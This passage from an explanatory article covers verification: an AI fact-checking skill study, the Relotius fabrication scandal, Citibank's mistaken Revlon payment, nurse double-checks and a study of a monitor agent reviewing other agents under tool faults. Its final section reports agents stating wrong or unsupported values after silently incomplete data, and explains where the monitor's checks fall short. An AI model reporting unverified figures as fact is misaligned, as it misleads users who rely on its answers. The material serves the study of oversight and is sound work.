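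A second test used 199 newer claims and the open web. To prevent the agent from simply finding somebody else's verdict, Chen and colleagues restricted it to documents published before each claim's release date. These are the shares of correct verdicts:

| Model | AVeriTeC, without skill | AVeriTeC, with skill | Open web, without skill | Open web, with skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 74.8% | 54.5% | 60.1% |
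| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.4% | 74.2% | 39.7% | 46.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73.9% | 76.9% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66.9% | 69.1% | 56.4% | 62.9% |

The gains on AVeriTeC were 2.2 to 4.8 points, or about 11 to 24 more correct verdicts. Qwen's gain was the smallest and could be due to chance. The gains on the open web were larger, at 5.6 to 7.0 points, but with only 199 claims they amounted to 11 to 14 more correct verdicts.

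Accuracy also hides weak performance on some labels. Chen and colleagues therefore calculated macro-F1, which gives the four labels equal weight however often each occurs. GPT-4o's macro-F1 rose from 43.9% to 50.2%, still well below its accuracy of 74.8%.

With GPT-4o, the skill made the agent read almost nine times as much text per claim and raised the cost of each check from 1.11 to 7.03 cents. The time per claim rose only from 43 to 51 seconds. Checking 1,000 claims with the skill would cost about $59 more and yield about 40 more correct verdicts, or roughly $1.50 for each additional correct verdict. With GPT-4o-Mini, each additional correct verdict would cost about 7.5 cents.

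Chen and colleagues emphasise a 61% saving, but that figure compares different models. GPT-4o-Mini with the skill cost 0.43 cents per claim and was 3.4 points more accurate than GPT-4o without it. The comparison is useful for someone choosing between the two models, but someone who already uses the smaller model will pay about six times as much per claim after adding the skill.

### Why the original guidelines hardly helped

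The researchers then changed one part of the system at a time, a method called ablation. In one version, the agent received AFP's original guidelines. In another, it could use the rewritten skill while searching but not while reaching a verdict. The accuracy on AVeriTeC was:

| Version | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-Mini |
|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 70.8% | 69.4% |
| AFP's original guidelines | 71.2% | 70.6% |
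| Rewritten skill, searching only | 73.8% | 72.4% |
| Rewritten skill, searching and verdict | 74.8% | 74.2% |

The original guidelines added only 0.4 points for one model and 1.2 for the other, or about two and six more correct verdicts. Rewriting the guidelines added a further 3.6 points for each model, or about 18 more correct verdicts.

On its fact-checking page, AFP tells journalists to check a quotation by looking for a recording or an official transcript. Journalists can work out how to search for these, but the rewritten skill gives the agent a search template, which combines the speaker's name and the topic with terms such as "official transcript" or "press conference".

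Such templates can lead an agent to different evidence. One claim was that President Trump had made vaccines voluntary in the United States. Without the skill, the agent found an order that encouraged vaccination and a separate vaccine requirement for soldiers, and called the evidence conflicting. With the skill, it searched for Trump's statements and executive orders, learned that state and local governments hold most authority over public health, and correctly called the claim refuted.

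Most of the gain came from better searching, which makes sense because an agent can't reach a sound verdict if the decisive document never appears in its results. Chen and colleagues cite earlier systems that were 54.2% to 72.8% accurate when they found their own evidence, and more than 81.6% accurate when people supplied it.

The ablation suggests that a profession's rules help an agent more when someone rewrites them as specific actions than when the agent is just given the staff handbook. The two prompt lines tested on faulty tools fit this pattern. A general reminder to check each result did almost nothing, while requiring a status line of OK or FAILED worked well.

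But the rewriting changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show which change mattered. It removed irrelevant material, divided the rest into files that the agent opened when needed, and made the instructions more specific. The shorter length may have helped because models can overlook a relevant passage in a long text. Splitting the skill further into separate versions for searching and for reaching a verdict brought no consistent benefit.

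Claude Opus 4.7 may also have contributed its own knowledge. Even if it added no new rules, it had to decide what a good search query looks like, and it is much newer than the two models in the ablation. Some of the improvement could therefore come from a stronger model's guidance to weaker ones. To measure this, the researchers would need to test a skill that Claude wrote without AFP's guidelines. They cite research in which skills that agents derived from their own work gave little or no benefit, which makes it less likely that Claude's knowledge contributed but doesn't rule it out.

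Both models in the ablation date from 2024. A current model might be able to turn the original guidelines into useful steps by itself, in which case the rewriting would matter less.

### A quotation and a percentage

Two of the claims that Chen and colleagues describe in detail show how the same strictness can help or harm. The first concerned Amy Coney Barrett's 2020 confirmation hearing for the US Supreme Court. According to the claim, she said that she has seven kids and is used to stupid questions.

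Without the skill, the agent found that Barrett had held up a blank notepad at the hearing to show that she was using no notes, and on that basis it called the claim supported. The notepad is no evidence that she said the quoted words. People who invent quotations often place them in a real setting, which makes them more believable.

With the skill, the agent searched for a transcript and a video, and treated the notepad and the remark as separate questions. It confirmed that Barrett had used no notes but found no primary source for the remark. It correctly answered "refuted".

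The label was right, but the reasoning may have gone too far. The hearing was public, so the agent could reasonably have rejected the quotation if it had read a complete transcript and not found the remark. Chen and colleagues report only that the agent found no source for the wording, so "not enough evidence" would have been the more careful answer.

The agent wrongly gave that same answer to the second claim, that 52% of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas. It took the claim to refer to 2020. Without the skill, the agent found estimates of 53% to 54%, including 53.52% for 2022, judged them close enough and correctly called the claim supported.

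With the skill, the agent planned twice as many searches and aimed them at official sources such as Nigeria's statistics office and the United Nations. It found the 2022 estimate and a speech from October 2020 in which President Buhari gave the figure as 52%. But Buhari cited no data, and the agent found no official statistic for 2020, so it judged the evidence insufficient. Chen and colleagues call this reasonable but perhaps too conservative.

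A rule that states how precise the evidence has to be would work better than one that tells the agent to be less strict. The two percentages differ by about 1.5 points over two years. They are consistent if the urban share was growing by about three quarters of a point a year, which is plausible for a country whose cities are growing. An agent could accept an estimate from a nearby year after allowing for normal change, and still require exact wording for a quotation.

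AFP's rules suit an organisation that can drop a claim. The agency chooses claims it expects to be able to disprove, and publishes nothing if it can't find strong evidence. An agent usually has to answer the question it receives. If the shop owner asks whether March sales were about $53,000, an agent with the full total of $52,900 should say yes, even though no record contains the figure $53,000.

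Accuracy scores also weight all mistakes equally. Failing to confirm Nigeria's urban population lowers the score as much as endorsing an invented quotation, though the second error would usually do more harm. Chen and colleagues give one example of excessive strictness but don't report how many such cases there were. The overall gain means the skill corrected more verdicts than it made wrong, but a user who needs definite answers would want to know the second number.

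### The reporter whom the checkers believed

A checking desk can also be strict about small facts and still miss an invented story. In December 2018, Der Spiegel revealed that one of its reporters, Claas Relotius, had fabricated much of his work. The magazine and its website had published about 60 articles that he wrote or co-wrote. The magazine's checking department, the Dokumentation, had about 80 staff at the time, around 50 of whom verified texts.

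A three-member commission investigated, and Der Spiegel published the findings as *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). Two of the members worked for Der Spiegel, but the report is very critical of the magazine. Relotius refused to speak to the commission, so the report relies on his colleagues' accounts and on documents.

Relotius specialised in reportages, long narrative articles based on what the reporter has seen and heard. The magazine's rules required less verification for reportages than for news, particularly for descriptions of places and social settings. Since 2001, one checker had handled almost everything from Relotius's department, whatever the country or subject, and rarely consulted the specialists. Other checkers noticed that his manuscripts had unusually few corrections.

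Relotius used this arrangement. He asked the checker to look again at minor points and told him that other passages needed no search because the local police had supplied the information. When a detail was contradictory or impossible to verify, he said he had seen it himself or read it in files on site.

Knowing a writer can help a checker. Janssen told Detel about a journalist who always wrote "Daisy" or "Donald" when he didn't know someone's first name, a habit the checkers eventually learned to spot. Such knowledge helps with honest mistakes, but familiarity with Relotius made his colleagues less critical.

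Several people noticed problems in Relotius's articles before he was exposed. In 2015, a reader checked one article with a Google search and sent the editors a calm, detailed list of errors, but received no reply. In 2017, colleagues from Der Spiegel's television company found a boy Relotius had written about and discovered that parts of the article didn't fit. They accepted Relotius's explanations, partly because they assumed that the Dokumentation had checked the story.

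Juan Moreno, a reporter who had co-written an article with Relotius about a militia at the US border, exposed him. In November 2018, Moreno emailed his doubts to the checker in confidence. The checker replied that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. Moreno then took his evidence to the head of the department, who passed it to Relotius and asked him to respond. Two weeks after Moreno's first warning, the magazine printed a cover story with scenes from the Pacific island state of Kiribati, which Relotius had never visited.

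Moreno travelled to Arizona at his own expense and filmed two of the militiamen, who said they had never met Relotius. When confronted with the videos, Relotius showed his editors an email from one man's wife that seemed to prove he had been there. He had altered the email, in which she had originally asked how he could write a long story about the militia without having visited. To show how easily anyone could fake such proof, Moreno set up an email address almost identical to another that Relotius had cited and sent the editors an absurd confession from it. The editors finally found the wife's original email when they had Relotius's work account opened.

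### Missing records and misplaced trust

Lucas Graves, a researcher at Oxford University, told the Bangor Daily News (2018) that checking of this kind isn't designed to catch deliberate fabrication. If a reporter describes a private conversation in a distant country, the only record may be his notes, and a checker can't verify the scene by looking up names and dates.

But missing records can't explain the whole affair. The reader in 2015 needed only a search engine. Moreno found one militiaman's real name in the *New York Times* and his profile on Instagram, and the commission notes that an editor could have contacted him there. Relotius also wrote about a supposed former prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, and a Brookings article points out that the US government keeps careful records of the people it has held there.

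The heads of the Dokumentation reached a similar conclusion in January 2019, acknowledging that very careful checking could have exposed the fabrications if the checkers had doubted Relotius's basic honesty. This is easier to see after a confession, and a department that treated every reporter as a possible fraud would get little done. But the checkers had also missed many ordinary factual errors that might have raised such doubts.

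Both causes were therefore at work, but trust did more damage. It led the checkers to accept the reporter's word where no record existed, and gave them a reason not to look for the records that did. Schuler reports in *Telling it like it is* that Moreno had never met Relotius and believes this helped him. Fehrle, who served on the commission, writes in *The Relotius Scandal* that the reporters' department mistook mutual control for mistrust.

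The commission's proposals address both causes. Reporters would have to keep photographs, contact details and recordings, and show that they had visited the places they described. Each week, a random draw would select one article for a deeper check of notes, recordings and telephone numbers. Another draw would select an article to go unchecked, so that writers couldn't rely on the Dokumentation to correct careless work.

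Random checks are effective against someone who cheats repeatedly, but much less so against a single false story. If every article had a 2% chance of a deeper check, and such a check always exposed an invention, a reporter would have a 2% chance of being caught after one invented article, 18% after ten, and 70% after sixty.

### A tool output with no second record

An agent can face the same difficulty when a tool is its only source of information about an event. The shop's bank deposit is a separate record of its March sales, but some outputs have no separate record. Suppose the shop's agent asks a second agent to phone a supplier about a $3,000 order. The second agent reports that the supplier agreed to a 10% discount, which is plausible, but nobody else heard the call.

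The first agent could ask the second to repeat or explain its report, but this would be like asking Relotius to answer Moreno's evidence. Even if the second agent is honest, it could have misheard an offer to consider a discount, and it would then repeat the mistake.

A recording would be better evidence if the telephone software saved it and the calling agent couldn't edit it. This corresponds to the commission's rule that reporters keep recordings. The developer has to arrange the recording before the call. The developer could also compare a random sample of recordings with the agent's reports, including reports that looked normal.

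The first agent could also write to the supplier, as AFP wrote to Orbán's press office. It should take the address from an earlier invoice, not from the calling agent's report, because wrong contact details in the report would lead it back to the same wrong source. A written reply would also provide a record, which the telephone call did not.

If the agent can get neither a recording nor a reply, it should keep the discount separate from the facts it has confirmed. It could tell the owner, "The calling agent reports a 10% discount, but I haven't been able to confirm it with the supplier." Rejecting the report would repeat the mistake in the Nigerian case, because an unconfirmed discount may well be real. The owner can plan for a bill of either $2,700 or $3,000 and put off any decision that depends on the lower price until the invoice arrives.

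## Second review in a bank and in hospitals

Relotius deceived the people who checked his work, but a second reviewer can also fail when everyone is honest. Two people may share a false belief or rely on the same incomplete record. In August 2020, three people approved a Citibank payment of about $900 million that none of them meant to make. Hospitals have a similar problem because the second nurse often hears the expected answer before checking a dose.

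### Three reviewers at Citibank

Under a bank's four-eyes rule, one person, the maker, enters a payment, and a second person, the checker, compares it with the original instruction before it takes effect. Large payments may also need authorisation from an approver, who is usually more senior. The rule makes theft harder, because a dishonest maker needs an accomplice. It also gives the bank a second chance to catch slips such as an extra zero.

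Citibank administered a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. On 11 August 2020 it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them about $894 million of its own money. This matched the principal Revlon still owed, which wasn't due until 2023.

The federal court in New York found that, to pay the interest, staff entered the transaction in the bank's loan software as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan. They then had to keep the principal from leaving the bank by setting three fields, called "front", "fund" and "principal", to divert it to an internal account.

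The maker set only the "principal" field. He and the checker worked for a contractor in India, and the approver was a Citibank manager in Delaware. All three believed that setting this field was enough, although the bank's manual listed three fields to set.

The software then displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, with a prompt to confirm. The staff expected this, since they were paying $7.8 million in interest. The warning didn't include the amount, so it would have looked the same if they had set the fields correctly.

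The next morning, staff found the error during a routine comparison of the previous day's transactions. They first suspected a software fault because they still thought they had set the fields correctly. A judge ruled in 2021 that lenders who had refused to return about $500 million could keep it, but an appeals court reversed the ruling in September 2022, according to Torys' *Revlon erroneous payment decision reversed on appeal* (2022).

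The checker and the approver could both confirm that the maker had set the "principal" field. They would have found the mistake if they had calculated the total about to leave the bank, which was about $902 million, more than a hundred times the intended amount. Comparing the transfers with the loan records wouldn't have helped. The judge found that they matched what the lenders were owed "to the penny", according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Denies Citibank Bid to Recoup Some of Mistaken $893M Payments* (2021).

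The review the next morning caught the error because it examined the money that had moved, which a reviewer could see even with a false belief about the three fields. Citibank could have run a similar check before the payment if the maker had first entered $7.8 million as the expected total and the software had blocked anything larger.

### Double checks on 5,140 doses

Many hospitals require a second nurse to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The check is independent if the second nurse works from the original prescription without knowing the first nurse's result, and primed if she sees or hears that result beforehand. In *Independent Double Checks*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), a US organisation, gives the example of a nurse who primes her colleague by holding up a syringe and saying that it contains 5 units of insulin.

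In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) studied these checks on nine wards of an Australian children's hospital. Observers recorded how 298 nurses gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients. A reviewer who didn't know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observations with the patients' records to find errors.

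Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses, and nurses completed one for 93.5% of them. Only 36 doses, or 1.0%, received an independent check. Another 92.5% received a primed check, and the second check was incomplete or missing for the remaining 6.5%.

For the other 1,577 doses, nurses could choose whether to ask a colleague. The table compares double-checked doses with the rest. An odds ratio below 1 means errors were less likely, or less serious, with a double check. The brackets give the 95% interval.

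| | Double check required | Double check optional |
|---|---|---|
| Doses | 3,563 | 1,577 |
| Share double-checked | 93.5% | 26.3% |
| Odds ratio for an error | 0.89 (0.65–1.21) | 0.71 (0.54–0.95) |
| Odds ratio for greater potential severity | 0.86 (0.65–1.15) | 0.75 (0.57–0.99) |

Where policy required the check, neither result was statistically significant. *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, an article in Hospital + Healthcare by researchers from the study, slightly overstates the evidence when it says large studies have confirmed that double-checking as nurses practise it has no safety benefit. Only 231 doses in the study went without a complete check, and the confidence interval is wide enough to include a useful benefit. The study also included too few independent checks to establish whether they work.

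The better result for optional checks is harder to explain. Independence probably isn't the reason, because only 1.7% of optional checks were independent, according to Patient Safety Solutions. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have chosen to make, perhaps because something about the dose worries them. They were also more likely to ask for an optional check when they weren't multitasking, and they may make fewer errors then anyway.

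*Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* reports 29 errors that nurses could still have caught at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses checked the step that was wrong and didn't notice the mistake.

### How a check turns into a confirmation

Hospitals often require independent checks without explaining how to do them. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) examined the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. Of these, 63% required independent double checks, but only 26% explained how to do a check or why independence matters. In a separate survey, one medication safety officer thought that nurses often ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?"

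Many staff also prefer to check together. ISMP cites a 2016 study in which only a quarter of practitioners considered independence essential, and three-quarters thought it better for both people to check at the same time. Working together is quicker and friendlier, and a nurse may feel that silently repeating a colleague's work looks like distrust. Junior nurses may also hesitate to contradict senior ones.

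Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) suggest a more precise procedure in *What are we doing when we double check?*. To check a count of pills, the second person should count the pills without knowing the first result, write down the number, and only then compare the two. Writing it down first matters because someone who sees a different number may start to doubt their own.

This works well for counts and calculations but less well for comparing a label with a prescription. The second nurse has to read one before the other, so whichever she reads first creates an expectation about the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues suggest reducing this effect with techniques such as reading the digits of an infusion rate from right to left.

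Pfeiffer and colleagues also distinguish checks from plausibility reviews, in which professionals use their own knowledge to judge whether something makes sense. A nurse can confirm that the syringe matches the prescription without noticing that the prescription itself is dangerous. The two tasks seem to require different kinds of attention. In an earlier experiment they cite, adding a question meant to prompt critical thinking to a checklist didn't help nurses find more clinical decision errors. They therefore recommend doing the plausibility review at a separate time or place.

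### Evidence for independent checks

There is little evidence that independent checks work better than primed ones. Koyama and colleagues reviewed 13 studies in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019) and rated only three as good quality. They found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm more than a single check does. No study compared error rates after independent and primed checks on real wards.

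One of the good studies used observations of 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital. The odds of an error were 56% lower when a second person checked the dose, and the checks were reported as independent. But the study was observational, so nurses may have double-checked different medicines from those they gave alone.

Another study was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which the researchers planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial. Pairs assigned to double-check caught the wrong dose in 33% of cases, compared with 9% for those assigned to a single check. For the wrong vial, the figures were 100% and 54%. Independent checks caught both errors more often than primed ones did. However, the double-check group handled insulin while the single-check group handled a different drug, and nurses may take more care with insulin whatever the policy is.

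Pfeiffer and colleagues offer a good explanation for the gap between the two errors. Nurses could find the wrong vial by comparing its label with the order, but to find the wrong dose they had to know what a suitable dose would be. Even a careful second check may therefore miss a mistake that is already in the order.

A newer review, *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), covers 14 studies of why nurses follow or skip the procedure. It recommends that the second nurse finish checking the prepared dose directly against the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. For the claim that this catches more errors, it cites Koyama and colleagues, whose evidence comes from the simulation. The recommendation is sensible, but the newer review does not test it independently.

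Zhao and colleagues show why records of double checks are poor evidence. A second signature can confirm that somebody took part, but not that they worked out the answer themselves. In one observational study, nurses double-checked at least 90% of the time on 11 of 15 steps, but independently repeated the dose calculation in fewer than a third of cases. A large Chinese hospital reported that staff carried out 100% of required independent checks, but it based this figure on inspections and nursing records.

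### The chance that both reviewers miss an error

Lean Blog's *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error* (2026) points out that two reviewers' miss rates can be multiplied only if their checks are independent. The usual argument for double-checking relies on this multiplication: if each reviewer misses 10% of errors, both should miss only 1%. But two nurses on the same busy shift may be looking at the same confusing label, so the conditions that misled one can mislead the other.

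Let p1 and p2 be the two reviewers' miss rates. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and positive if the reviewers tend to miss the same errors. Then:

**Chance that both miss = p1p2 + r√(p1(1−p1)p2(1−p2))**

The first term is the product of the two miss rates. The second is the covariance, the amount by which joint misses exceed what chance alone would produce. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, the standard deviation of a reviewer's result is √(p(1−p)), and the covariance is r times the product of the two reviewers' standard deviations.

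With two miss rates of 10%, each standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. If r is 0.5, the chance that both miss is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.055, or 5.5%. Other correlations give these results:

| Correlation | Both miss | Second reviewer misses an error that the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 32.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

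Even a correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the share of errors that get past both reviewers. At 0.5, the second reviewer catches almost half of the errors that the first misses, far less than the 90% expected from multiplying the two miss rates. If the miss rates differ, r can't reach 1, because both reviewers can't miss an error more often than the better one does.

These miss rates and correlations are illustrations. In practice, it is easier to measure what share of the first person's errors the second person catches. ISMP cites studies in which a double check caught 95% of errors, which would reduce a 10% error rate to 0.5%. It also cites a study of anaesthesia in which a double check caught 58%, which would reduce the same rate only to 4.2%.

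ISMP attributes this variation partly to where errors come from. If a nurse miscalculates a dose, a colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake, but a badly designed label can mislead both of them even if they work separately. Withholding the first result therefore prevents it from influencing the second reviewer, but doesn't protect against a source that misleads both.

Adding more reviewers doesn't solve this either. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of errors, and half of those are errors that nobody catches because they follow from a belief all reviewers share. If reviewers miss the other errors independently, two reviewers together miss 5.3% of all errors and three miss 5.0%. The third reviewer adds almost nothing, as at Citibank, where all three people were wrong about the same fields.

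### Rules for a second agent

An agent that reviews another agent's work should receive the task and access to the original source, but not the first answer, and should then obtain its own tool output. Software can enforce this separation more strictly than a hospital can, because an agent sees only the text that the software gives it, while a nurse may overhear a colleague or glance at the syringe.

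The reviewer's instruction should come from the user's original request, which here was the shop owner's request for total sales in March. If the first agent wrote the instruction, it might be "Check that these March orders add up to $41,200", which already contains the mistake. Similarly, asking a nurse to check the morphine tells her what to expect in the syringe, so it is better to ask her what the syringe contains.

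Withholding the answer isn't enough in the March case, because the payments tool returns at most 100 orders per request. These are the results of five ways to review the total:

| What the reviewer receives or does | Total it finds |
|---|---|
| Receives the first answer and the same 100 orders | $41,200 |
| Receives only the same 100 orders | $41,200 |
| Repeats the first agent's request | $41,200 |
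| Requests the orders one week at a time | $52,900 |
| Divides the bank deposit of $51,313 by 0.97 | $52,900 |

The first three reviewers agree with the wrong total, although the third never saw the first agent's work. The reviewer has to get its evidence by a method that the page limit doesn't affect, and the software could require at least one such method before accepting a review.

Using a different model may help with mistakes in reasoning, but it doesn't recover the missing orders. Changing the source therefore matters more than changing the model, at least when the suspected fault is in a tool output.

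The reviewer should submit its answer before anyone compares the two answers, as in Pfeiffer and colleagues' procedure for counting pills. The software can store both answers and calculate the difference, here $11,700. If the agents could discuss their answers first, the reviewer might abandon a correct total. When the answers differ, an agent or a person should look for the cause in the original records, since two agents with the same incomplete list could outvote one with the full list.

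A reviewer checking an action should calculate its effect as well as inspect the settings. If Citibank had used agents, a reviewing agent shown the screen and asked "Is the principal field set correctly?" could have repeated the human mistake. It would have been better to have the agent read the payment instruction and the manual, then state how much money should leave the bank and how much would leave under the current settings.

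The software should make plausibility review a separate task. Suppose the shop's agent prepares an order for 500 umbrellas, and the reviewer confirms that the quantity matches the owner's message. If the shop normally sells 20 a month, the owner may have typed an extra zero. A reviewer asked only to compare the two numbers could approve the order without considering whether it makes sense for this shop.

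### Cost and shared responsibility

In the Australian study, each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes. Halligan and colleagues cite an estimate that this amounted to 133 nurse hours a day in a 340-bed hospital, or about £1.3 million a year. Waiting for a second nurse can also harm patients by delaying urgent medicines.

A stricter rule may achieve little when staff don't have time to follow it. Zhao and colleagues describe a Malaysian neonatal unit that retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure. A year after the first observations, a second nurse checked 4.7% of drug calculations, down from 79.3%. The original study attributed the drop mainly to nurses having no colleague available or being reluctant to interrupt one.

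Agents don't have to find a free colleague to check their work, but a full second run can still double the cost of a task and makes the user wait. An independent review also costs more than a primed one, because the reviewer has to repeat the searches and calculations. There will be pressure to save money by giving the reviewer the first agent's output, which removes much of the benefit.

A second objection is that each reviewer may take less care because somebody else is also responsible. One of Halligan and colleagues' respondents worried about this and considered single checks safer and more efficient. Single checks would be safer if, for example, a careful person working alone missed 10% of errors, but two people who relied on each other each missed 20%, with a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, the chance that both miss an error would then be 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.12, or 12%, compared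 with 10% for the one careful person.

It's unclear whether agents relax in the same way. A developer can reduce the risk by not telling the first agent that a review will follow and by giving the reviewer a complete task of its own. The person who approves the action is a bigger concern. An owner who reads "checked by a second agent" may approve a payment without looking at it, so the approval request should show the evidence and the expected effect.

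Both objections are weaker if the developer reserves independent review for actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending money, deleting records or emailing every customer. ISMP likewise recommends that hospitals use a few well-placed checks on the most dangerous steps. It prefers barcode scanning to confirm the patient, drug and dose, and suggests a human double check for risks such as a wrongly programmed infusion pump.

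An American children's hospital added a second person's check of infusion pump settings to an existing pause in its radiology procedures. Zhao and colleagues report that the share of cases with this check rose from zero to 90%. Staff caught four programming errors before they reached a patient, and more than 90% of cases started without delay. The quality improvement project had no control group, so its results show that a targeted check is practical but not how much harm it prevents.

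An Italian survey of 89 neonatal units, *Medical error in neonatal units*, seems to contradict this advice. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting at least five errors a year, compared with units that checked all drugs (95% interval 2.1 to 18.6). But units with no double check didn't report frequent errors significantly more often than units that checked everything. If fewer checks caused the errors, the units with no double check should have reported frequent errors most often. Units that had more errors, or recorded them more thoroughly, may have introduced targeted checks in response.

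Better evidence may come from Britain, where researchers are preparing to remove unnecessary double checks in hospitals. The *SAM-I Work Package 3 Research Protocol* (2026) describes a feasibility study, which will first test whether hospitals can make the change.

If the shop reserved review for irreversible actions, the agent could draft a sales summary alone, but a $3,000 payment to a supplier would need review. The need for review also depends on how the output will be used. A wrong March total is easy to correct in a draft, but if the owner is about to put the total in a tax return or a loan application, the agent should have it reviewed first.

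Citibank's payment was large and hard to reverse, and the mistake got through even though three people had to approve it, so choosing the right actions to review isn't enough. For the $3,000 supplier payment, the second agent should read the owner's instruction and the original invoice, then record the payee and amount before it sees the pending payment. The software should block the payment if either detail doesn't match. The owner's approval screen should show the total about to leave the account, which Citibank's warning left out.

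## A monitoring agent that checks another agent's answers

A second agent can also watch the first one work and check its answer before the user sees it. Kaynar and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built such a monitor and tested it on agents whose tools failed. With the monitor, the agents gave more correct answers and fewer confident wrong ones. It helped least when a tool returned incomplete data without reporting an error, as the payments tool did in March.

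### Thirty tasks and nine kinds of fault

The agents worked in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with real files, small databases, a local web server and a limited command line. They had eight tools, including ones for reading files and querying a database. The easiest of the 30 tasks needed two tool calls and the hardest at least seven.

In each faulty run, the software broke one particular call. Three of the nine faults were temporary (timeouts, network errors and locked databases), so a repeated call had a 50% chance of working. The other six persisted no matter how often the agent retried. Every task could be solved another way, for example with a different tool or data source.

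Four agents attempted each task three times with each fault that applied to it, for a total of 2,100 faulty runs. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the final answers with the correct ones. It marked an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value.

"Fabrication" here includes wrong answers that the agent did not invent. In one example, an agent received half the rows of a table, added them up and reported revenue of $32,000 when the true figure was $48,750. An answer of $41,200 for March would also count as a fabrication.

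### Incomplete data and refused access

These are the results for each fault, averaged over the four agents:

| Fault | What the agent receives | Correct | Fabrication | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Some of the rows, or rescaled numbers, and no error | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | Corrupted data | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | A refusal from the operating system | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
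| Timeout | No reply in time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | An error from the web server | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | A refusal from the web server | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Failed command | An error code | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | A message that the item doesn't exist | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Locked database | A message that the database is busy | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

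Partial data caused by far the most fabrication. The 38.3% rate probably understates the problem, because in about 100 of the 324 partial-data runs, the agent never made the targeted call or the fault left the output unchanged.

Kaynar and colleagues attribute the pattern to "silent ingestion", in which the agent accepts damaged data on first contact and builds its answer on them. Half a table is easier to mistake for valid data than a refusal is. To test this explanation, they broke the same calls again and varied only what came back. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. The size of the effect depended on the model. DeepSeek-V4's fabrication rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with a refusal, while the rate for the small Llama-3.1-8B fell only from 37% to 33%.

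Agents rarely repeated a call that seemed to have worked. In 91% of the 609 runs with a partial-data or malformed-output fault, they repeated the call at most once. More repetition probably wouldn't have recovered the data, because these faults damaged the output each time.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the model does. Their data support this, but the difference is modest, with the type of fault explaining 6.1% of the variation in fabrication and the model 3.8%. The choice of model also matters, since overall fabrication rates ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. But a better model wasn't enough, because even DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 27.2% of its partial-data runs.

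### How the monitor works

The monitor combines ordinary software with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the four agents. It starts only after an error appears in the agent's record. It then reads the record after every step, along with a count of repeated calls and consecutive errors. If the agent keeps repeating a call that can't succeed, gives up too early or drifts to a different question, the monitor sends it an instruction, such as to try another source. It can send up to five instructions per run.

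The monitor also checks the final answer. An early version only asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. The model was judging correctness with no way to check it. Of the 118 answers it vetoed, 39 were correct, 46 were wrong, and the other 33 were presumably honest reports of failure.

The later version leaves most of the work to code:

1. The software extracts the main values from the answer. If it finds none, it asks the agent to restate its result.
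2. If the task calls for a sum, an average or a count, the software recalculates it from the rows that the agent retrieved. It rejects the answer if the two differ.
3. For other values, the software searches the tool outputs and rejects the answer if none of the values appears there. This is called grounding.
4. A model checks only whether the answer addresses the question. Its instructions forbid it to judge the arithmetic or to reject an honest report of missing data.

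After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once, so a mistaken veto doesn't necessarily cost a correct answer.

Recalculation has to come before grounding because a correct total may not appear in any tool output. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes tests for agents written in Java, includes a stricter check that fails an answer if any quantity in it is missing from the tool results. This check catches an invented number beside a genuine one, which Kaynar and colleagues' rule would miss. But it could also reject the correct total of $52,900 if the agent had added up the 130 orders itself.

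### What the monitor changed

Kaynar and colleagues ran the same tasks in several other set-ups. In one, the agents received a short instruction to say when data was unavailable and never to state a value they hadn't obtained from a tool. In another, the agents had to act without first writing out their reasoning.

| Set-up | Correct | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
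| Agent alone | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Agent alone, no written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |
| Honesty instruction | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| Monitor, final checks in code only | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |

Over 2,100 runs, the full monitor produced roughly 225 more correct answers and 135 fewer fabrications. However, it requires a lot of extra computation, averaging 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent itself took 11 steps. Nearly all of those calls are for watching the agent work, since the final checks add at most one. The honesty instruction adds almost no computation and achieved more than half of the full monitor's reduction in fabrication, though it didn't help agents find correct answers.

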